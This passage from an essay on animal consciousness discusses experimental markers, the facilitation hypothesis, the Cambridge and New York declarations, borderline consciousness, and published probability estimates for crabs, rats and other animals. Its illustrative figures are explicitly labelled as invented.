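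Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, objects that the neurons' activity might reflect only a decision about whether there was a light. Any animal that acts on an unclear signal must settle on one answer, and something in its brain must differ depending on the answer. If such a difference were enough to show consciousness, almost every active animal would count as conscious.

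This criticism of the strongest conclusion seems right. The experiment shows that a crow's brain forms a judgement about what is there, stores it and can use it to guide different actions. This is good evidence of access consciousness in Block's sense, and people who accept a workspace theory have reason to think the crow saw the light consciously. The experiment gives no such reason to someone who doubts that access brings experience.

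According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have never successfully adapted the techniques for separating conscious from unconscious vision to rodents, whose eyes and brains specialise in detecting motion in dim light. The case that rats are conscious rests on other evidence, such as brain areas they share with us that seem important for human emotion. So we have one sort of evidence for monkeys and crows that we lack for rats, although few people conclude that rats are less likely to be conscious than crows.

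Ehret and Romand (2022), in *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, looked in published recordings for brain activity with the same timing as in people who report being aware of something. In people, one such signal peaks about 200 to 250 milliseconds after an image or sound begins, and activity may then spread more widely. They found similar signals in several mammals and one bird species, but the results for one fish, one cephalopod and one insect species were inconclusive. An insect's brain is so small and so differently built that we shouldn't expect the same delays even if it is conscious.

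### The facilitation hypothesis

Birch wants to use what we know about people without first choosing a theory of consciousness. His facilitation hypothesis is that perceiving something consciously, rather than unconsciously, makes it easier to use a group of mental abilities on it. He suggests three abilities that might belong to this group.

The first is trace conditioning, or learning across a gap in time. In Clark and Squire's experiment, only people who noticed the pattern learned to blink in time. But other researchers have since found a form of trace conditioning in sleeping people, so it may not always require awareness.

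A second candidate is quickly learning that a rule has changed. In a 2018 experiment by Eoin Travers and colleagues, people saw arrowheads and then had to indicate which side a target appeared on. The target sometimes tended to appear on the side the arrowheads pointed to, and sometimes on the other. People adjusted to a change in this rule within 100 trials when they could see the arrowheads. When the arrowheads were masked so that people couldn't see them, they still biased responses toward the side they pointed to, but people didn't adjust when the rule changed.

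The third is learning to connect information from different senses, where the evidence is weaker. In the McGurk effect, seeing a speaker's lips changes which syllable people hear. In one experiment the effect disappeared when people weren't aware of seeing the lips, but the McGurk effect involves perception rather than learning. In 2018 Ryan Scott and colleagues reported that people could learn to link sights and sounds that they perceived only unconsciously, though some of them may have consciously heard a sound without recognising the word.

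Finding these abilities in an animal would be some evidence of experience, but a critic could say that the animal uses them unconsciously. Birch proposes testing whether masking affects the animal as it affects people. If the same mask stops the animal from using any of the three abilities but leaves simpler learning intact, the most likely explanation may be that it has blocked conscious perception.

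This approach still depends partly on theory. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, argues that trace conditioning is clearly evidence of consciousness on only a few theories, so people who hold other theories have little reason to accept it. He raises the same objection to the rest of unlimited associative learning. Some people also reject the hypothesis itself. Phillips doubts that people perceive anything unconsciously, and if they don't, there is nothing to compare conscious perception with.

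Birch can reply that he is looking for evidence rather than a definition, and will revise the list as we learn more about people. That is reasonable, but the method will be persuasive only if people with different theories come to agree on at least some of the listed abilities.

### Testing a bee or a crab

Bees have at least some of the abilities in this group. In one experiment, honeybees learned to expect sugar about five seconds after a smell but, unlike the people who blinked in time, didn't show that they had learned how long the gap was. Bumblebees can learn intervals. When a second drop of sugar came 6, 12 or 36 seconds after the first, they waited longer before sticking out their tongues if the interval was longer. Nobody has shown both abilities in bees in a single task.

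Bees also learn quickly when the colour that means nectar changes. Bumblebees that had learned to find sugar at scents arranged in a circle or a cross later preferred pictures of the same shape, and bees have also recognised by sight a shape they had felt. These results suggest that bees can carry information from one sense to another, but we don't know how much of that connection they have to learn.

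Experimenters could next mask what the bees see by flashing a coloured pattern, following it immediately with a jumble of shapes, and varying how long the pattern lasted. They would use the same patterns and durations for four tasks. In the simplest, sugar would arrive while the pattern was still visible. The others would test whether bees can learn across a gap, adjust to a changed rule, and link the pattern to a shape they had felt.

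With invented numbers, a result that supported consciousness might look like this, where 50 per cent is what a bee would get by guessing:

| Pattern lasts | Simple learning | Learning across a gap | Changed rule | Linking touch and sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 65% | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 20 milliseconds | 69% | 51% | 50% | 51% |
| 30 milliseconds | 74% | 71% | 73% | 70% |
| 40 milliseconds | 76% | 74% | 75% | 72% |

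Bees can learn something from even the briefest pattern, so their eyes must detect it. The other three abilities all appear when the pattern is shown for between 20 and 30 milliseconds. If these abilities only needed a stronger signal, we would expect each to appear at a different duration and to improve gradually. Crump and Birch think a shared threshold across many tasks would be convincing evidence that bees perceive some things consciously and others unconsciously.

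Gutfreund could still object that the threshold only marks the point at which information enters the bee's working memory, and that the bee experiences nothing above or below it. Nothing in the table rules this out. But the same objection applies to other people, except that they can tell us what they saw. The experiment would show that bees have a division like the one between conscious and unconscious perception in humans, and a sceptic would then need a reason to think that only the human version involves experience.

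For shore crabs, researchers would first have to find out whether they have these abilities. One experiment could test whether a crab can learn that a flash on its left means there will be mussel on the right ten seconds later, and then adjust when the sides are swapped. Another could test whether it recognises in the light a shape it has felt in the dark. If crabs passed both tests, experimenters could then shorten the flash. They couldn't use the durations that work for people, because an eye that responds faster than ours might clearly see a flash that we would miss.

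### The nematode problem

Birch's method is a demanding version of a common approach, which is to look for markers, features that make it more likely that an animal is conscious without proving it. Shininess was once a marker of gold in the same way. The eight criteria for pain in decapods are also markers.

The philosopher Kristin Andrews argued in 2024 that this approach has a problem with animals that most people assume are unconscious. The nematode *C. elegans* learns to avoid harm and takes more risks when it is hungry. If these behaviours count as markers of consciousness in a crab, they should count in the worm too. Andrews says we must then either accept that the worm may well be conscious, reject those markers, or, as she chooses to do, stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.

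Birch would choose the second, at least for simple learning. His approach counts only abilities that seem to depend on awareness in people. A little arithmetic shows why this matters:

odds after finding a marker = odds before × (share of conscious animals that have it ÷ share of unconscious animals that have it)

Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that an animal is conscious, and then find that it has an ability shared by 90 per cent of conscious animals. The chance rises to only about 27 per cent if 60 per cent of unconscious animals also have the ability, but to about 69 per cent if just 10 per cent of them do.

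Nobody knows the real percentages, because to measure them we would already have to know which animals are conscious. This problem is the strongest part of Andrews's case. Experiments on people are a partial substitute, since they show which abilities a human brain can use without awareness. But a crab's brain might do unconsciously what ours does only consciously, or the reverse.

Which animals appear conscious also depends on the markers chosen. Nieder relies on working memory and voluntary attention, and finds clear signs of both in mammals and birds, simpler signs in some fishes, and none in reptiles or amphibians. He thinks evidence is generally lacking in invertebrates, with honeybees a possible exception. But Ehret and Romand cite an experiment in which people held information in working memory for up to four seconds without being aware of it. If that result is right, working memory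 is weaker evidence of consciousness than Nieder's argument requires.

### Which assumption to start from

Andrews proposes that scientists should assume all animals are conscious and study what their experiences are like and how their nervous systems produce them. She thinks we need a well-supported theory of consciousness before we can tell which animals are conscious, and that studying a wider range of animals will help us find one. A very simple animal such as *C. elegans* would be useful because researchers have mapped every connection between its neurons.

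Assuming that all animals are conscious could lead to good experiments, but it isn't evidence that they are. If the worm isn't conscious, a theory based on its nervous system won't be a theory of consciousness. Researchers also couldn't compare conscious animals with animals that lack consciousness, which might have shown them what consciousness requires. They could still compare an animal when it is awake with the same animal under an anaesthetic, but that helps only if the animal is conscious when awake. The assumption also covers sponges, which have no neurons.

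Nieder's opposite assumption, that behaviour is unconscious until shown otherwise, also has a difficulty. Birch's 2025 article presents the dispute as a conversation between three characters. The sceptic argues that a scientific explanation should cite only causes already known to exist and to be able to produce the effect. On this view, we may not explain a dog's behaviour by its excitement until we have independently shown that excitement can cause such behaviour.

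The moderate character replies that we have shown in our own case that feelings can affect behaviour. Birch, for example, went back to a museum because he had enjoyed his last visit. It is simpler to suppose that a dog chasing a ball is excited than that it has an unfelt state with the same effects. This argument is good for dogs, whose brains and behaviour are fairly similar to ours. It is much weaker for crabs, because we have less reason to think that similar behaviour in a crab has a similar cause.

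Gutfreund recommends a third option, which is to assume nothing either way. He thinks no experiment could settle the matter, since scientists can observe only behaviour and brain activity. But we can judge some answers more likely than others without being certain, and we already do this with people who can't speak.

The arithmetic above starts from assumed odds. Someone who gives the animal an 80 per cent chance of being conscious will raise that only to 86 per cent after finding the weaker marker, while someone who starts at 20 per cent will rise to 27. Both have reasoned correctly but still disagree, and only markers that are rare in unconscious animals would bring them much closer together.

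The best assumption may also depend on what we use it for. Hampton would treat a yelping dog as if it were in pain, because ignoring real pain would be worse than comforting a dog that felt nothing. But he wants stricter standards for scientific claims about how and why consciousness occurs. So a person can protect crabs from boiling water and still think nobody has shown that they feel it.

### The Cambridge and New York declarations

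Scientists have twice tried to state publicly what they agree on about animal consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 22 neuroscientists signed the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness in 2012. The declaration states that all mammals and birds, and many other animals, including octopuses, have the neurological structures that generate consciousness.

The Cambridge Declaration seems to assume that we know which brain structures generate consciousness. People who think mammals need a cortex to be conscious and people who think the midbrain is enough could both accept its conclusion about mammals, for different reasons. Its claim about octopuses is harder to defend on anatomical grounds, because an octopus has neither a cortex nor a vertebrate midbrain.

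The 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness states the strength of the evidence more carefully. It claims "strong scientific support" for consciousness in other mammals and in birds, but only "a realistic possibility" in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at least cephalopods, decapods and insects. By early 2025, 536 scientists and philosophers had signed it. Birch, one of the organisers, sees it as a sign that attitudes have changed. The signatures don't show what share of researchers agree, because those who disagreed had no reason to sign.

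Lau objects that the New York Declaration exaggerates the support for consciousness in mammals and birds. The experiments on monkeys and crows are open to other explanations, and nobody has managed similar ones with rats. One can accept this and still believe that dogs and crows are conscious. Lau has a good case if "strong scientific support" means experiments that separate conscious from unconscious perception. If the phrase also covers similar brains, shared ancestry and agreement among many rival theories, it seems fair for mammals and somewhat generous for birds, which lack a layered cortex like ours.

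His objection doesn't affect the declaration's claim about crabs. Someone could think that crabs probably feel nothing and still accept that there is a realistic possibility that they do.

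## One scale or several: more conscious, or more likely to be conscious

The New York Declaration puts mammals and birds ahead of crabs only in the sense that we have better evidence for them. It is easy to read such a list as a ranking of how conscious the animals are, which is a different claim. Someone who says that a rat is "more conscious" than a crab might mean any of three things:

- The rat has more experience than the crab, as one bath can hold more water than another.
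- Their experiences differ in particular respects, such as how much detail they contain or whether they include memories of the past.
- We have better reason to think that the rat has any experiences.

Any of these could be true without the others. Crabs might have vivid experiences that we have little evidence for, and we could be almost certain that an animal is conscious while thinking its experiences are faint.

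### Can an animal be slightly conscious?

In *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness*, Irwin (2020) argues for a continuum of consciousness. Brains and behaviour changed gradually during evolution, so he finds it implausible that consciousness appeared suddenly. He thinks awareness became more detailed, and more closely connected with memory, as brains became larger and more complex. Fish, amphibians and reptiles have tens of millions of neurons, most mammals have hundreds of millions, and most primates have billions. He thinks all vertebrates probably have basic experiences, and that these are more detailed in animals with more cells in the cortex. But he expects consciousness to take many forms, because each species' brain evolved to suit its own surroundings.

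Gradual evolution is a good reason to doubt that there was a first conscious animal whose parents felt nothing, but a weaker reason to think that an animal with detailed experiences is *more* conscious than one with simple experiences. If you take off your glasses, you see less detail, but few people would say you are less conscious.

In *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, Carruthers says it makes no sense to talk about degrees of phenomenal consciousness. He accepts that a patient can be partly awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, and that a person might barely make out a shape in the mist. But he says it is definitely like something to be partly awake.

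In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2023) argues that the main objections to the idea that consciousness comes in degrees fail. Whether it does depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and Lee thinks most theories imply that it does. In *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, Lee and Mankowitz add that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others, even if the question confuses some people.

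Integrated information theory gives "more conscious" a clear meaning, namely a higher value of Φ. The meaning is less clear in other theories. On a workspace theory, a signal might reach two of the brain's systems or twenty, so broadcasting comes in degrees. A workspace theorist would still have to explain why a signal that reaches more systems is more conscious, and not just more useful.

### Is there a sharp line?

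A property can come in degrees and still have a sharp lower limit. A millionaire has far more money than someone with a penny, but the person with a penny still has some and the person with nothing has none. Baldness is different, because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that consciousness is like baldness in this respect. He thinks there are only four possibilities:

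- Nothing is conscious.
- Everything is conscious, including electrons.
- There is a sharp line between what is conscious and what isn't.
- There are borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that something is conscious.

The first two are very hard to believe, so Schwitzgebel concentrates on the others. He points out that most scientific theories tie consciousness to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. None of these theories gives a reason to draw the line at one exact point.

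Schwitzgebel finds no point, either between species or in a developing baby, where many abilities appear together. We would expect one if consciousness began the way water freezes, as a defender of a sharp line could suggest. Water cools gradually but freezes suddenly, and many of its properties change when it does. If consciousness appeared suddenly while everything else changed slowly, it would seem to make little difference to what an animal does.

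The simplest conscious animals might have only a tiny speck of experience, which Schwitzgebel calls a "luminous penny", but he finds it hard to say which animals those would be. Lizards have complex vision, so if a lizard is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than one grey dot. The same is true of ants and snails. Anything with only a speck would have to be so simple that calling it conscious would come close to saying that everything is conscious.

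That reply assumes that what a lizard experiences is roughly as detailed as what its brain detects. Blindsight gives some reason to doubt this. Still, it would be odd if the amount of experience fell to almost nothing in exactly one kind of animal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued, on evolutionary grounds, that there are grey areas between conscious and unconscious life.

The main argument for a sharp line is that we can't imagine a borderline case. We can imagine a snail feeling something or feeling nothing, but nothing in between, because even a very faint feeling is a feeling. The philosopher Michael Antony makes the argument more carefully. To understand a vague word such as "bald", we must be able to imagine a series of people with less and less hair. Antony argues that we can't imagine a similar series for consciousness. We can't gradually add a point of view, because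 anything with a point of view is already conscious. We could gradually add brain structures, but our concept of consciousness doesn't tell us which structures matter.

Schwitzgebel replies that this sets an impossible test. To imagine a borderline state from the inside, we would have to imagine what it is definitely like to be in a state that isn't definitely like anything. He compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald, and concluding that nobody is borderline. He adds that our concept of consciousness may just be incomplete, as the concept of life was in 1500, when people could talk about living things without knowing what the borderline cases were.

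This is a good reply to the argument from imagination, but it doesn't show that borderline cases exist. To show that, Schwitzgebel relies on the idea that consciousness depends on physical processes that come in degrees. People who think experience is a basic feature of the world, separate from those processes, can reject that idea.

As Schwitzgebel explains, the philosopher Michael Tye thinks that consciousness must be vague if it consists in a physical arrangement, but also that we can't conceive of a borderline case. Tye therefore proposes a sharp basic property, consciousness*, which all matter has. An animal is conscious when its matter is arranged in the right way, and it may be indeterminate whether a particular animal has that arrangement. This proposal has the drawback of giving electrons a property closely related to consciousness, and it still allows animals that are borderline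 cases.

Schwitzgebel doesn't say how large the grey area is. It might contain only jellyfish and their relatives, or extend as far as lizards. If shore crabs are in it, even a complete account of a crab's brain wouldn't settle whether the crab is conscious, just as counting every hair on a man with thinning hair doesn't settle whether he is bald.

### Could there be no fact of the matter?

Papineau and Carruthers think there may be no fact about whether many animals are conscious, because our concept of consciousness may not settle what counts as conscious. They don't mean that these animals are halfway between conscious and unconscious.

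Schwitzgebel quotes an example from the philosopher David Papineau about an Inuit word for whale oil. Traders later introduced a petroleum product that looked and worked like whale oil. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything that looked and burned like whale oil, but not if it meant oil from whales. Nobody had needed to distinguish the two meanings before, so past usage couldn't settle the question.

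Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, explains how this could happen with consciousness. Suppose we discover that people's conscious states all do a certain job, such as broadcasting information through the brain, and that particular circuits in the human cortex do this job. When we think about our own experiences as "this sort of thing", we therefore pick out both the job and the circuits. In a crow or an octopus, very different circuits might do the same job. Papineau thinks nothing would then determine whether the animal's states are "this sort of thing".

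Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the concept of experience to the phrase "that sort of neighbourhood". Suppose a woman uses the phrase for rich areas with few guns, and the two features always go together where she lives but might not in another country. We could take her to a rich neighbourhood with many guns and ask whether the phrase applies. But we can't give someone a crow's mental state and ask whether it is the sort of thing they have been calling an experience.

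This is consistent with Carruthers's view that consciousness is all or nothing, though the combination is odd. He thinks each of our own states is definitely conscious or definitely not, but that the concept of consciousness we form from those states doesn't settle whether a crow's states are conscious.

Birch calls ordinary borderline cases a mild problem, because they would probably affect only a few species. Papineau's problem is much more serious, since it could affect birds, fish, insects, crabs and octopuses. It would also affect ethics. Birch thinks an animal's interests deserve higher priority if the animal consciously feels them being satisfied or frustrated, and for all these animals there might be no fact about whether they do.

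We use the concept of consciousness to make successful predictions, for example that people will probably remember what they consciously saw. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that the concept may refer to whatever explains that success. Birch doubts that this settles whether the concept refers to the job consciousness does or to the brain circuits that do it, because in humans both explain the same successes equally well.

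The argument depends on a kind of materialism which holds that consciousness is physical but that we can't tell from our concept of it which physical property it is. The problem doesn't arise for people who think "conscious" just means doing a certain job, or for most people who think consciousness isn't physical. Schwitzgebel is also unconvinced, because he thinks our experiences share one obvious property and we just don't know what it consists of. Even if Papineau is right, we could decide to use "conscious" for anything that does the job. Crows and perhaps crabs would then count as conscious, but only because of how we had chosen to use the word.

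### Five ways in which experience can differ

Doctors often place patients on a scale of consciousness that runs from coma through sleep to being fully awake. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argue that it would be a mistake to put animals on a scale like this. They propose five dimensions instead:

| Dimension | What differs between animals | A relevant test |
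|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail they experience through a particular sense | How small a difference between two colours or smells can the animal learn? |
| Evaluative richness | How finely they experience things as good or bad | Will the animal put up with more cold to get a sweeter drink? |
| Integration at a time | Whether all their experiences belong to one point of view | If the animal learns a task using one eye, can it do the task with the other? |
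| Integration across time | Whether experience flows smoothly, and whether they can relive the past or imagine the future | Does the animal prepare for something it will need tomorrow? |
| Self-consciousness | Whether they are aware of their bodies, or of themselves as having experiences | Can the animal use its own experience to work out what others can see? |

Perceptual richness needs a separate score for each sense. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual experiences. Even vision has several parts, including how much an animal sees at once and how small a difference it can notice. These scores also have to measure conscious perception, so a bee's ability to distinguish very similar colours counts only if it sees them consciously.

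Researchers have tested rats, iguanas and hermit crabs for evaluative richness. Rats would enter a colder chamber for a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh cold against sweetness on a common scale. Birch and colleagues note that nobody has compared how finely different species make such trade-offs. The statistical evidence that hermit crabs trade off shocks against shells is weak, so it is little help in judging where crabs would rank.

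Some people may lack full integration at a time. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that connects the two halves of the cortex. A patient who is shown different pictures on the left and right after this surgery may describe the right one while his left hand draws the left one. Some philosophers think he then has two separate streams of experience.

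Birds have no corpus callosum. Pigeons can transfer what they learn from one eye to the other when the image falls in the lower front part of their view, which they use for pecking. Nearly all pigeons fail when it falls elsewhere. An octopus has a brain and a ring of nerves above its arms that work partly independently, so it might have two points of view, or even nine. The evidence doesn't settle this, but if it were true, there would be no single answer to how conscious the octopus is, because each point of view could be conscious to a different degree.

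To test for integration across time, Birch and colleagues suggest using an illusion called colour phi. Two dots of different colours flash one after the other in different places, and people see a single dot that moves and changes colour halfway. If an animal saw the same illusion, its brain would be turning separate flashes into a continuous event. Planning involves longer periods, and the evidence for it is particularly strong in the crow family. California scrub-jays take the future into account when they choose where to store food, and ravens select tools they will need later, although critics dispute whether this involves imagining the future.

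Self-consciousness ranges from telling one's own movements apart from outside events to knowing that one is the subject of a stream of experiences. In one experiment, only apes that had learned they couldn't see through a barrier expected that others couldn't see through it either. This is some evidence that they used their own experience to understand others. It is less clear that these abilities are degrees of one thing. In *Are there degrees of self-consciousness?*, Millière questions the common assumption that it comes in degrees.

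### Why there is no single ranking

The dimensions don't give a single ranking of animals. An Asian elephant, for example, has a corpus callosum, so its experience may be more unified than a scrub-jay's, and it probably has a much richer sense of smell. But the evidence of planning is better for the jay. To say which is more conscious overall, we would have to decide how much unity matters compared with planning.

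Suppose we invent scores for the two animals, giving the elephant 8 points for integration at a time and 5 for integration across time, and the jay 5 and 8. If the dimensions count equally, each animal has 13 points. If we count the first dimension twice, the elephant has 21 and the jay 18, and counting the second twice instead reverses these totals. We know nothing about experience that shows which weighting is correct.

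If one animal were ahead of another on every dimension, it would rank higher however the dimensions were weighted. Birch and colleagues' argument therefore rules out a complete ranking of all animals, but it still allows some comparisons. Even then, the higher-ranked animal might only have richer or more complex experiences, and Carruthers and Lee disagree about whether that would make it more conscious.

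All five dimensions are meant for describing animals that are conscious. We could fill in much of the table for a robot that recognises colours, avoids damage and plans a route, without learning whether it experiences anything. In 2023 Leonard Dung and Albert Newen proposed a two-tier framework that deals more directly with whether an animal is conscious. It uses strong and weak indicators to assess which species are conscious. Separately, it describes how their experiences differ by giving each species a profile with ten dimensions, which cover how animals learn, reason and form abstract categories as well as what they experience.

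This is an improvement, because a species can have many weak indicators and an interesting profile even if there is no good case that it is conscious. But the framework still depends on which indicators count as strong, and people with different theories will disagree about that. Much of a shore crab's profile would be blank. We know something about how shore crabs learn and what they avoid, but hardly anything about whether their experiences, if they have any, form a single stream.

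### Published probabilities

Some researchers have put numbers on how likely various animals are to be conscious. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know which animals it should try to help. He found no existing theory of consciousness satisfactory, so he relied on his intuitions after reading widely. When he asked himself what had influenced his numbers most, he identified four factors:

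- how long ago the species and humans shared an ancestor
- how similar its brain is to ours
- how sophisticated its behaviour seems
- how many neurons it has

He didn't combine these with a formula. He calls the probabilities "made-up" and says he has little reason to think they are accurate. He published them partly because numbers make it easier for others to disagree with him. His neuron count for the gazami crab, the only crab on his list, is a guess based on a figure for lobsters. He thinks most experts would find his probabilities for mammals too low, though he adds that people who doubt that many animals are conscious are less likely to spend their careers studying the subject.

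In 2019 Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues published their separate opinions after a long project on invertebrates at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The four had disagreed about whether to publish numerical probabilities. Marcus Davis gave wide ranges. Peter Hurford gave single figures, and said that the project had raised his estimate for fruit flies from about 10 per cent to 30 per cent. Daniela Waldhorn used words instead, calling octopuses "very probably" conscious, crabs, crayfish, honeybees and fruit flies "probably" conscious, and ants, spiders and cockroaches "possibly" conscious. Jason Schukraft gave no estimates because he worried that readers would copy the numbers and ignore the uncertainty.

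Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes a more systematic method that Rethink Priorities used later. It starts with the 2019 opinions of Davis, Waldhorn and Hurford, and adjusts them for evidence about behaviour:

1. Reviewers judge how likely a species is to have each of a list of features that may indicate sentience.
2. A computer uses these judgements to simulate 10,000 possible sets of features for the species.
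3. It compares each set with the features that sometimes occur unconsciously in humans.
4. If the animal has more of these features than unconscious human processes do, its probability of sentience goes up. If it has fewer, the probability goes down.

Duffy limits the size of the adjustment by raising the ratio of the animal's score to that of unconscious human processes to the power of ¼. An animal with twice their score then has its probability multiplied by about 1.19 instead of 2. She says the choice of ¼ is somewhat arbitrary, and that ½ or ⅙ would have been just as reasonable. If the reviewers couldn't tell whether an animal has a feature, the calculation treats the feature as absent, which counts against animals that few people have studied.

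| | Muehlhauser: chance of consciousness | Davis: range for sentience | Duffy: median chance of sentience (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 75% | 60–95% | 95% (71–99%) |
| Chickens | 70% | 50–90% | 90% (63–99%) |
| Trout or salmon | 60% (trout) | No estimate | 33% (8–91%) (salmon) |
| Octopuses | No estimate | 30–90% | 78% (44–99%) |
| Bees | No estimate | 2–50% | 42% (4–91%) |
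| Fruit flies | 10% | 5–50% | 33% (7–92%) |
| Crabs | 7% | 5–60% | 31% (8–85%) |

In all these estimates, cows and chickens are more likely to have experiences than crabs and fruit flies, but the probabilities given for crabs and flies differ. The distinction between consciousness and sentience doesn't explain this difference. Every sentient animal is conscious, so sentience can't be more probable than consciousness. Yet Duffy's figure for the sentience of crabs is more than four times Muehlhauser's figure for their consciousness.

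Duffy's method may not tell us much more about crabs than Muehlhauser's, although it sounds more objective. The median for crabs was 31.1 per cent before the adjustment for behaviour and 30.8 per cent after it, so the final figure comes almost entirely from what three people thought in 2019. The similarity between the figures for crabs and salmon is even less informative, because the 2019 opinions didn't cover salmon and Duffy used the starting probabilities for crabs instead.

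Rethink Priorities has also said that there is no good argument for giving pigs, chickens, carp and salmon less than a 30 per cent chance of being sentient, or the invertebrates it studied, including crabs, less than 1 per cent. Duffy's range for salmon starts at 8 per cent, well below that 30 per cent minimum.

The organisation is better known for its "welfare ranges", which people sometimes mistake for probabilities of sentience. A welfare range estimates how intense an animal's best and worst experiences can be, relative to a human's. The published median for crabs is 0.023, but this figure already includes a reduction for the chance that crabs feel nothing. A low number could therefore mean that crabs probably feel nothing, that any feelings they have are weak, or both.

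### Combining the theories

We can also estimate an animal's chance of being conscious by dividing our confidence among the theories. For each theory, we multiply our credence in it (how likely we think it is to be right) by the chance that the animal meets its condition, then add up the results:

chance of consciousness = *c*₁*p*₁ + *c*₂*p*₂ + *c*₃*p*₃

Here *c* is our credence in a theory and *p* is the chance that the animal meets its condition. The numbers below are invented, and they use the three main views about what an animal must represent:

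| What consciousness requires | Credence | Crab's chance of meeting the condition | Rat's chance of meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world model with a point of view | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| A self-model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Awareness of its own mental states | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

For the crab, this gives 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.004 = 0.544. For the rat, it gives 0.495 + 0.27 + 0.04 = 0.805.

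Someone who finds the strictest view more convincing might have credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 instead. The crab's chance of being conscious then falls to 0.28 and the rat's to 0.568. Both people think the rat is more likely to be conscious than the crab, but they disagree about whether the crab is more likely conscious than not. They could disagree this much even if they agreed about every experiment on crabs and rats.

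The rat is more likely than the crab to meet each of the three conditions, so it stays ahead whatever credence we give each view. Changing the credences could reverse the order of two animals if each did better than the other on a different view.

Even if both animals turned out to be conscious, we couldn't infer from the rat's higher number, 0.805 against 0.544, whose experiences were richer or more intense.

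The calculation assumes that one of the three views is right, but they have several rivals. Suppose we give a fourth theory a credence of 0.2 and reduce the other three credences in proportion. If the fourth theory requires a cortex for consciousness, the crab's chance falls from 0.544 to about 0.44. If it is integrated information theory, and we think a crab has a 0.95 chance of being conscious on that theory, the crab's chance rises to about 0.63. The rat's chance is about 0.84 in both cases, so the choice of theories affects our estimate for crabs much more than our estimate for rats.

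The calculation also assumes that each view's condition is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If a world model were necessary but only half of the animals with one were conscious, the crab's original figure would fall from 0.544 to about 0.32. And if there is no fact about whether a crab is conscious, as Papineau thinks possible, the crab's figure isn't the probability of anything.
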